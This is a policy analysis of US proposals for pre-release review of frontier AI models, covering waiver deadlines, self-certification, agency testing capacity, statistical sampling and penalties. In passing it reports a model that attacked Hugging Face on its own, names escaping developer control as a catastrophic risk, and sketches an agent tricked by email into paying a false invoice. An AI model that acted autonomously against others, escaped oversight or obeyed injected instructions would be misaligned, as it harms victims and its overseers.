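No US federal law requires a company to certify a general-purpose AI model, or get approval, before releasing it. Since 2024, state and federal lawmakers, the White House and the AI developer Anthropic have proposed ways to fill that gap. The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Only Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would treat an agency's failure to respond as approval, and it concerns waivers from existing rules, not the safety of frontier models. Most of the others would let a company release a model without waiting for the government to respond.

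### Silence grants the request: the SANDBOX Act

The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Cruz introduced on 10 September 2025, would create a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that relaxes some rules while a company tries out a product. A company could seek a waiver from almost any federal agency rule that affects its AI product, including rules that Congress ordered the agency to write. For example, a company that wants to sell a driverless car without a brake pedal could ask for a waiver from the safety standard that requires one.

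The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), explaining the benefits it expects, what could go wrong and how it would reduce the risks. OSTP's director has 14 days to send the completed application to NHTSA, the agency responsible for the standard. NHTSA then has 90 days to approve or deny the request and record its reasons, and it may ask for one 30-day extension. If NHTSA does not decide in time, the director must presume that it does not object, and may proceed with the application. This happens at most 134 days after the company applied, even with the extension.

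Under the bill, the director "may proceed" but does not have to, and no waiver takes effect until the company signs a written agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The waiver is therefore not quite automatic, though the consumer group Public Citizen describes it that way. An agency head who missed the deadline might still be able to block a waiver by refusing to sign, but the bill doesn't specify what happens in that case.

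The written agreement is meant to protect the public, but it would offer less protection if NHTSA never recorded a decision. The agreement must set out how the company will reduce the risks NHTSA described in its decision, and the company must warn consumers about the risks NHTSA identified. Without a decision, NHTSA would have described no risks for the company to reduce or warn about.

Refusing a waiver takes an agency much more work than letting the deadline pass. The agency must explain how the waiver could endanger health or safety, damage consumers' property or lead to unfair or deceptive practices, and how likely this is. It must also explain why it can't approve part of the request or fix the plan. If it would accept a safer plan, it recommends changes. The company then has 60 days to make them, and the agency has at most 60 more days to review the revised plan. Approval also requires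 a written record, so the easiest option for an overstretched agency is to do nothing before the deadline.

If an agency refuses a waiver, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns. If it has, the director can approve the waiver over the agency's objection. The director can also apply for waivers that would advance AI in the United States. If an agency refuses one of those, the director replies to the agency and then judges whether that reply is good enough. Other companies can later apply to use any waiver granted this way.

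A waiver lasts two years. The director must renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years, unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and can't correct the breach. The company must report harmful incidents within 72 hours, but the director can revoke a waiver only for a breach of the agreement, after giving the company 30 days to correct it. The bill has no equivalent of a stay if a product turns out to be dangerous while the company is keeping its agreement. Agencies would then have to rely on whatever laws and rules the waiver left in place.

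Cruz's supporters argue that the bill would let companies experiment while keeping them accountable. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites a sandbox that Utah opened to all industries in 2021 and more than fifty countries with sandboxes for financial services. In the committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, the chip designer Arm says a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. These are reasonable arguments for a sandbox, but a sandbox can work without a rule that treats an agency's failure to respond as approval.

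Public Citizen objects to that rule and to the director's power to overrule agencies. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. Lawfare points out that the programme could not waive federal statutes, cancel state laws or take away consumers' right to sue. For example, most AI medical devices would still need an FDA order before sale, because a statute requires it.

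Legilist, a bill-tracking site, lists no action on the SANDBOX Act since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it.

### The company certifies itself: California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to meet safety duties, including writing safety plans and being able to shut a model down. Early versions would have let a developer avoid most of these duties by certifying that a model didn't need them.

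The developer had to make this judgement before training the model. It could claim the exemption if it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties. It had to allow a safety margin and consider how others might modify the model later. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would be no more capable, on relevant tests, than a model already known to lack such capabilities.

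The developer would then have sent a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certification under penalty of perjury that gave the basis for its conclusion, and would not have needed a reply. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption". Like a European company that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk, a developer that got this judgement wrong would have skipped the work that might have revealed the mistake.

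Some critics of the clause said that nobody could rule out a dangerous capability in a model that did not exist yet. Others, especially start-ups and their investors, feared criminal charges for an honest mistake. The second fear was exaggerated, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and the bill also protected good-faith errors that a developer promptly reported and corrected. But the two objections reinforce each other. If nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do, a careful lawyer will advise against swearing to it, and the developers most willing to sign may be the least careful.

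The exemption also lost much of its purpose in June 2024, when legislators limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. This excluded most of the small developers that might have wanted an exemption. Legislators removed the exemption that summer. In August they dropped the planned division and the perjury penalty for the bill's remaining compliance statements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

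The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is less demanding than SB 1047 was. Under the accord, a company should back up its internal controls and outside audits with an internal team that checks the controls and an independent board committee that receives the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. However, the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

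### A waiting period without approval: Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models early.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) first decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. A model that could help build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. An earlier draft said 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

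The 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners are supposed to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

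The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that hears nothing can therefore legally release its model on day 31, but it could also release it on day one or never show it to the government. The closest match among the older regimes is no-objection clearance, except that here the law doesn't make the company wait.

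Companies may have less choice than this suggests. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

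All this happened before the framework was ready. It probably gave developers a reason to wait, similar to the one that leads California insurers to waive their 60-day deadline.

De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but argues that the June cases left the basic rules undefined. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Nobody had specified when the period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. About 100 organisations had early access, under criteria the government had not published.

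De Mooy wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model by default. To keep restricting the model, officials would have to name the legal power they were using and explain why. In every case, they would have to choose from a short list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal.

De Mooy's rule of release by default would mainly limit informal pressure, because under a voluntary framework the developer already has the legal right to release its model, even one that could help criminals break into hospitals or power grids. The rule would make the government choose between using a legal power to stop the release and allowing it. But the government may not have a suitable power. Export controls, for instance, address foreign access, but a model can also be used to cause serious harm within the US.

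The public still does not know whether the finished framework settles these questions. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the administration shared a draft with the leading developers in July. The administration says it completed the framework on 1 August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the government has described the framework only in general terms, as a review of certain models whose developers keep the code private. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download may therefore fall outside it.

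Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four federal offices on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group asked the court to order the release of the unclassified parts by 30 September. The White House replied that some of the testing has to stay secret and that it does not have to publish all unclassified material.

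The first half of that reply is fair, since publishing the tests would help developers prepare for them and might also help attackers. But the reply doesn't explain why the length of a review or the effect of a missed deadline should be secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined published thresholds with classified assessment methods.

The NSA expects to use the framework widely. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has examined, or whether any developer has released one after 30 days without a government response.

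### The government must act to stop a release

Two related bills in the House of Representatives would let developers release a model as soon as they publish a report on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act around the time of Trump's order. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft closely follows state laws in California and New York and a bill that had passed in Illinois. In July, Obernolte introduced a more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

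| | Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public, before or at release | Public, before or at release |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside checks | Every six months for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers, plus assessments at least every six months for the largest |
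| Ways to stop a model | Court injunctions for violations | Court injunctions and emergency orders |
| State laws | Three-year ban on laws that regulate model development | Ban, with no end date, on new developer duties about transparency, audits and incident reports |

The FRONTIER Act would require an AI developer to publish a report on a model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and the role of any outside testers. The bill bars developers from knowingly including false or misleading information about these subjects, but it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Breaking the rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. Publishing the report would not start a waiting period, and no agency would have to respond.

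The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review each incident report that a developer submits, and each regular summary of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its own models. The bill sets no deadline for these reviews. It also would not require officials to review the reports that developers publish when they release a model, which are the documents most like a safety certification.

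Both proposals apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. De Mooy warns that better algorithms weaken such thresholds by letting developers get the same capability from less computing, and that inexpensive changes after training can make a model more capable without putting it over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law to cover a dangerous model that falls below it.

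The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must threaten to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The power would not cover a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed people in separate incidents.

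In an emergency, the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. A developer that receives one on 1 March must stop at once and has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest, so the Secretary then has five days to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time.

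Government delay can help the developer even after a provisional order has stopped a model. Under the bill, the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after a decision on any hearing the developer asked for. If that decision comes after 15 April, the provisional order will have expired and the Secretary can no longer issue a final one. The Secretary also can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

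Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could face up to ten years in prison. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer might lose about six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. In return, the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out some informal pressure of the kind developers faced in June, but it might not prevent export controls that the government justified on other grounds.

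Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge to do so. This would better protect developers against a mistaken or politically motivated order. But officials would need to gather enough evidence to persuade a court while the model presumably stayed in use, and an agency that had never examined the model would struggle to do this quickly. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because the government restricted its models in June, though any company with the same experience would too.

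Other members of Congress want more done before release. Lau and colleagues describe two bills from July 2026. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before developers deploy them. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a way to shut down the most powerful systems. The same month, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an industry-backed regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers.

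### The government must approve

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework is the strictest of these proposals because it would require government approval. It would also make companies file quarterly certifications under penalty of perjury.

A bank charter authorises a company to operate and doesn't cover each product it sells. If an AI charter worked the same way, a company would be kept out of the business if the government didn't act on its application. But once it had a charter, it could keep releasing new models even if nobody read its quarterly certifications. Futures exchanges already work this way, registering once and then certifying their own contracts.

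The perjury penalty raises the same difficulty as in SB 1047, though how serious it is depends on what a company must swear to. An executive can check whether the company ran its planned tests in the past three months. It is much riskier to swear that the company's models pose no unacceptable danger, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the executive knew otherwise.

Executive Order 14409 doesn't stop Congress from adopting a charter system by statute. Its licensing clause provides only that the order itself creates no licensing requirement.

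### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and bills that the old one has not passed by then will lapse. Cruz will also lose control of the committee that has the SANDBOX Act, so the bill's rule on agency silence is unlikely to advance soon.

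Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, is in line to lead it. In October she published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). That role could range from voluntary help for developers to a condition of release, so the effect of a regulator's failure to respond would depend on the eventual bill.

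Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

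Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat voted to override. His preference for companies to police themselves suggests that he would veto a charter system. A bill that relies on published reports and emergency orders may have a better chance, since it would not make developers wait for permission.

States could act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already requires frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a model. The law also provides for regular recommendations on whether to update its key definitions, and an update could change which models it covers.

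Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may determine how far states can go. As introduced, the bill would stop states from trying to reduce catastrophic risks by requiring developers to obtain a certification or other approval before release. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state could then require developers to wait for its approval, even if federal law let them release a model the day they published their report.

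## Can an agency check an AI safety certification before the clock runs out?

A specialist agency could probably check a narrow claim about a handful of frontier models within 30 days if it had several times the money the US testing body has now. It could not confirm a general claim that a model is safe, or keep up with filings on every product companies build on those models.

### The people who would do the checking

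Three public bodies have staff who specialise in testing or supervising the most capable models: the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is a small unit of the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it in 2026.

| Body | Money and staff | Work so far |
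|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan; less than a third of the UK institute's staff | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | More than 30 models tested by July 2026 |
| AI Office (EU) | 71 people in its two main enforcement units | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |

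CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, because it counts the loan, which adds about $5 million to CAISI's funding this year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing.

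The think tank thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns it. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Money would not solve everything, because people who can test frontier models can easily earn more at the companies that make them. CAISI also has no permanent head, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to White House staff.

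The UK institute is in a stronger position. The government announced another £120 million for it in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked US developers in September to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, which would be more than half of a 30-day waiting period.

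The EU's two enforcement units expect to add about 40 posts during 2027, which would bring them to about 110 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

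### How fast they work, and how fast models arrive

There are few public figures on how long a single evaluation takes, but the totals give a rough idea of the pace. The UK institute opened in November 2023, and its parent department, DSIT (2026), reports that it had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, which is about one a month. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, which works out at perhaps one and a half a month. Some of those evaluations may have covered only one kind of risk. Both bodies presumably work faster now than when they started.

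Developers produced at least eight notable models between spring and October 2026: Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. That is also more than one a month, and the list leaves out many smaller models and updates. On average, then, the testers can roughly keep pace with the most important releases.

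But averages don't show when models arrive close together. US officials had to deal with Mythos 5, Fable 5, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 in June alone. Suppose an agency has three teams, and a full evaluation takes a team 20 working days. If four filings arrive on the same Monday, no team can start on the fourth until four weeks later, when a 30-day waiting period has two days left.

Evaluations take this much work because a model's score depends heavily on how the tester sets up the model. The Institute for Progress says testers have to try different tools and instructions to find out what a model can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty. Less thorough testing can make a model look safer than it is. In July the UK institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate a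 model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder still to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and make a serious mistake along the way, so a tester has to check every step. No standard process for this exists yet.

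### Is 14, 30 or 90 days enough?

The White House settled on 30 days for its voluntary reviews after the government had wanted 90 and the industry had reportedly wanted 14, according to SC Media. The security specialists it interviewed disagreed about whether 30 days is enough, partly because they had different ideas of what a review is for.

Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian thinks 30 days is enough because the risks under review, such as bioweapons and hacking, are known categories, and applying a framework to them is fairly straightforward once it exists. His argument seems right for repeating an established test, but weaker for a risk that nobody has built a test for. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The model misbehaved on its own rather than helping a criminal, and a review limited to Meinke's categories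 could easily miss that.

John Watters of the security company iCOUNTER called a 30-day review a reasonable start, but he wanted reviewers to study how attackers would use a model at scale and how much faster it would make them. That is a much bigger question than whether the model can break into a test network. Diana Kelley of Noma Security thought even a 90-day review would be only one checkpoint, because the risks keep changing after release.

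Running an existing set of automated questions probably takes days. Finding the best setup for a new model takes longer, and an experiment that compares people working with and without the model's help could take months. A 14-day period would therefore allow time only for the automated questions, while 30 days would leave some time to work on the setup. Ninety days might allow a small experiment with people, but by then the developer may have a newer model ready.

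The agency also needs time to act on the results. To object, it has to write reasons that a court will uphold. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports government approval of AI models but warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology. Outside review takes time as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The paper proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and accepts that these would add time and cost.

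Longer reviews do harm too. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Doc McConnell of Finite State, another security company, told SC Media that early-access schemes and secret benchmarks delay the release of models to network defenders, while attackers use whatever tools they can already get.

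In October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. A defender would want such a model as early as possible and would want criminals to get it as late as possible. Neither a 14-day nor a 90-day period achieves both, which is the reason to give selected partners access first, though this helps only the defenders who are selected.

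### The model, the product and the next update

Even a thorough review covers only what the agency tested. A frontier model is usually one component of a product, and the other components can change what the model does.

Suppose an agency finds that a model, working as a chatbot, almost never helps with fraud. A software company then connects it to customers' email and bank accounts and lets it make payments. Nobody has tested whether a stranger could trick it by email into paying a false invoice. The agency's test could not have checked this because the chatbot had no way to pay anyone. Kelley makes the general point that a review has to consider what a model can access, how much it can do without a person, and which safeguards are switched on.

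Edwards reports that developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can measure what the model can do. Testing these versions is a sensible way to find dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards on the public version work. To check a certification about safeguards, an agency needs the finished product and may need to test each way of accessing the model separately.

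Updates cause a similar problem. A developer may retrain a model, change its standing instructions or give it a new tool, and any of these could invalidate an earlier test result. But if every change needed a new certificate, a product that changes weekly would never get through a 30-day waiting period. Under most of the regimes described so far, the company decides which changes require a new one.

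### How many tests would it take?

Some certifications contain claims that an agency can quantify. Suppose a company certifies that its customer-service agent reveals another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The agency runs *n* test conversations and sees no failures.

If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the agency needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

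(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The calculation for the driverless trucks uses the same arithmetic.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A single failure raises the number for 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000.

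Whether 30,000 trials fit into a waiting period depends on how they are graded. If a program can spot a leaked account number, the whole test might finish overnight. If a specialist has to read each conversation for ten minutes, grading takes 5,000 hours, or about 30 people working full-time for 30 days. CAISSI's regular budget would barely pay for that many people.

A product with ten million conversations a day could fail almost 1,000 times a day and still meet the standard.

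The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand slightly reworded versions of the same question provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate trials. Real users will also differ from the testers, and who uses the product will change. A company might test its agent on adults who write in English, then sell it to a school. Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for the rare conversation that fails, and once somebody finds it, thousands of people can copy it. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among ordinary users is therefore little help in predicting how often the agent will fail under attack.

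*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5–20% of the time after minor changes to the prompt's format.

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify AI systems statistically. A regulator first publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. A tester then feeds the system randomly altered inputs from that range, such as photographs of pedestrians with added glare, and calculates an upper limit on how often it fails. The system passes only if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. The method uses the model's confidence scores but doesn't require the tester to see inside the model. The test is repeated after a significant update.

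The first step may be more valuable because it supplies the kind of figure the AI Act leaves out. An agency or a competitor can disprove a false certificate if it comes with a published failure rate and input range.

The second step is less convincing, at least for frontier models. The method assumes that a model's confidence scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), either directly or after a mathematical adjustment. This assumption often fails for language models reading text with random typing errors, and then the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can still be close, as in one comparison where the method put a system's reliability at 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

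Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's automatic braking system, as a proof of concept, not a test of a real car. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. To turn test results into an upper limit on the failure rate, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes few assumptions and therefore needs a lot of data. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ test images, or more than 70,000 years of testing at a million images a second. The method is more practical for looser limits, but a regulator would be reluctant to accept those for a car's brakes.

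It also leaves out deliberate attacks, fairness, and anything outside the chosen range of inputs. Deliberate attacks are the main concern in certifying that a model won't help someone build a weapon.

### What silence tells a buyer

If an AI product has gone through a waiting period without the agency objecting, how much should that reassure a hospital that wants to buy it?

Take the earlier example of 1,000 filings, 50 of them (5%) for unsafe products, but with a review share of 30%. The agency examines 300 at random, including about 15 unsafe ones, and catches 80% of those, or 12. As before, it never objects to a safe product. That leaves 988 cleared products, of which 38 are unsafe:

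38 / 988 ≈ 3.8%

The hospital started with a 5% chance of buying an unsafe product, and that chance fell to 3.8% when the agency raised no objection. If staff had examined every filing, they would have caught 40 of the 50 unsafe products, leaving 10 among the remaining 960, or about 1%.

The 3.8% is an average of two very different groups. About 1% of the products that staff examined and let through are unsafe, while the rate is still 5% among those that nobody examined. The hospital would learn far more from knowing which group its product is in than from knowing that the deadline has passed.

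An agency can do better by targeting the riskiest filings. If the 300 filings it examines include 40 of the 50 unsafe ones, it catches 32, and the unsafe share of cleared products falls to about 1.9%. The agency would need a way to spot risky filings before examining them in full, and a dishonest company will try to make its filing look routine.

All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real values for AI. Buyers also have less information than they did. In June 2026 the White House told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to the Hindustan Times. NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out that month, so publication apparently did not stop completely. But without regular publication, a hospital can't tell whether the government found nothing wrong with an American model or never tested it.

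### Would penalties keep companies honest?

If an agency can't examine most filings, it has to rely on companies' fear of getting caught. Suppose a false certificate lets a company launch early and earn an extra $100 million, and that the authorities detect one false certificate in ten. The penalty then has to exceed $1 billion for lying to lose money on average. If the company also had to give back the $100 million when caught, the penalty would have to exceed $900 million.

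The maximum fines in current laws and bills reach $1 billion only for very large companies or very long violations.

| Rule | Maximum fine | What it takes to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most obligations | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Turnover of about $33 billion |
| EU AI Act, misleading information | 1% of worldwide turnover, or €7.5 million if higher | Turnover of about $100 billion |
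| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1,000 violations |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | $1 million a day | 1,000 days |

The EU's fine of up to 3% of turnover could deter Google or Microsoft, whose turnover is far above $33 billion, if authorities imposed it. For a start-up with a turnover of $200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, which is small compared with a gain of $100 million. The Act's highest fines, of up to 7% of turnover, are for prohibited uses of AI, not for false certificates.

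Besides paying fines, a company might have to withdraw the product, and injured customers might sue. Executives who lied could face criminal charges under some laws. For a developer whose customers include banks and governments, a public finding that it had lied about safety could easily cost more than any fine in the table. Such a finding would matter less to a small company with no reputation to protect, or to one that expects to run out of money if it doesn't launch soon.

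If the authorities caught half of all false certificates, a penalty of $200 million would be enough to deter companies from filing them. Hiring more reviewers therefore discourages false certificates even among the filings no one opens, as long as companies can't predict which ones those will be.

### Could the workload shrink?

AI might do much of the reading. A model can go through hundreds of pages of another model's reasoning in minutes and flag the passages a person should see. This would help most with AI agents, because every step they take needs checking.

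It would not speed up everything, since human volunteers in an experiment would still need just as much time. Companies can also use the same tools to write more filings, as the SEC suspects fund managers are already doing. If the reviewing model resembles the one under test, it may share its blind spots. The 3/*p* rule also applies here. To show with 95% confidence that an AI reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous transcripts, an agency would need about 300 transcripts that it already knew to be dangerous, and the reviewer would have to catch them all.

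A better reason for optimism is that most AI products, such as apps that sort holiday photographs, carry too little risk to need a government test. A law that covered every AI product could leave an agency in the CFTC's position, with far more filings and fewer staff to read them. But a law limited to frontier models would produce far fewer filings, because only a few companies can afford to train them.

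At the pace of 2026, that might mean about 16 major models a year. The Institute for Progress sets aside about $38 million of its proposed $84 million for building and running tests, or roughly $2.4 million per model. That looks like enough for a serious evaluation, but the estimate assumes that tests can last for many years without major changes, which seems optimistic given how quickly models improve. It also leaves out updates. If each model had a significant update every month that needed its own certificate, the agency would face about 200 filings a year and have roughly $200,000 for each, less than the cost of one technical employee.

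## Which design choices would make the mechanism safer for AI?

The danger of a deemed-approval law for AI would depend largely on whether high-risk products can use it and whether companies gain legal protection when the deadline passes. Most other design choices, such as random audits and a power to suspend products, limit the damage from filings that nobody reads.

### Which products qualify

A legislature can list the products that may go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond in time, as Congress did for medical gases, or it can allow every product except those it excludes. Listing the allowed products is safer because somebody has to judge each type before adding it. But AI companies invent new types faster than officials could add them, so many harmless products would have to wait.

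Exclusions need a boundary, which proposals for frontier models usually base on computing power. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI wants the regulator to revise the figure regularly as algorithms improve, and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would also let officials designate companies that had clearly arranged their business to avoid the rules.

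A model's size is a poor guide to the finished product's risk. A small model with access to bank accounts can do more damage than a large one that only writes poems. A sensible law would therefore also exclude products that can cause serious, irreversible harm without a person's approval. If companies apply that test to themselves, as they do when deciding whether a system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, some will get it wrong without anyone noticing. Agency staff could quickly check eligibility when a filing arrives, though they would sometimes have to rely on the company's description.

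### When the clock starts and stops

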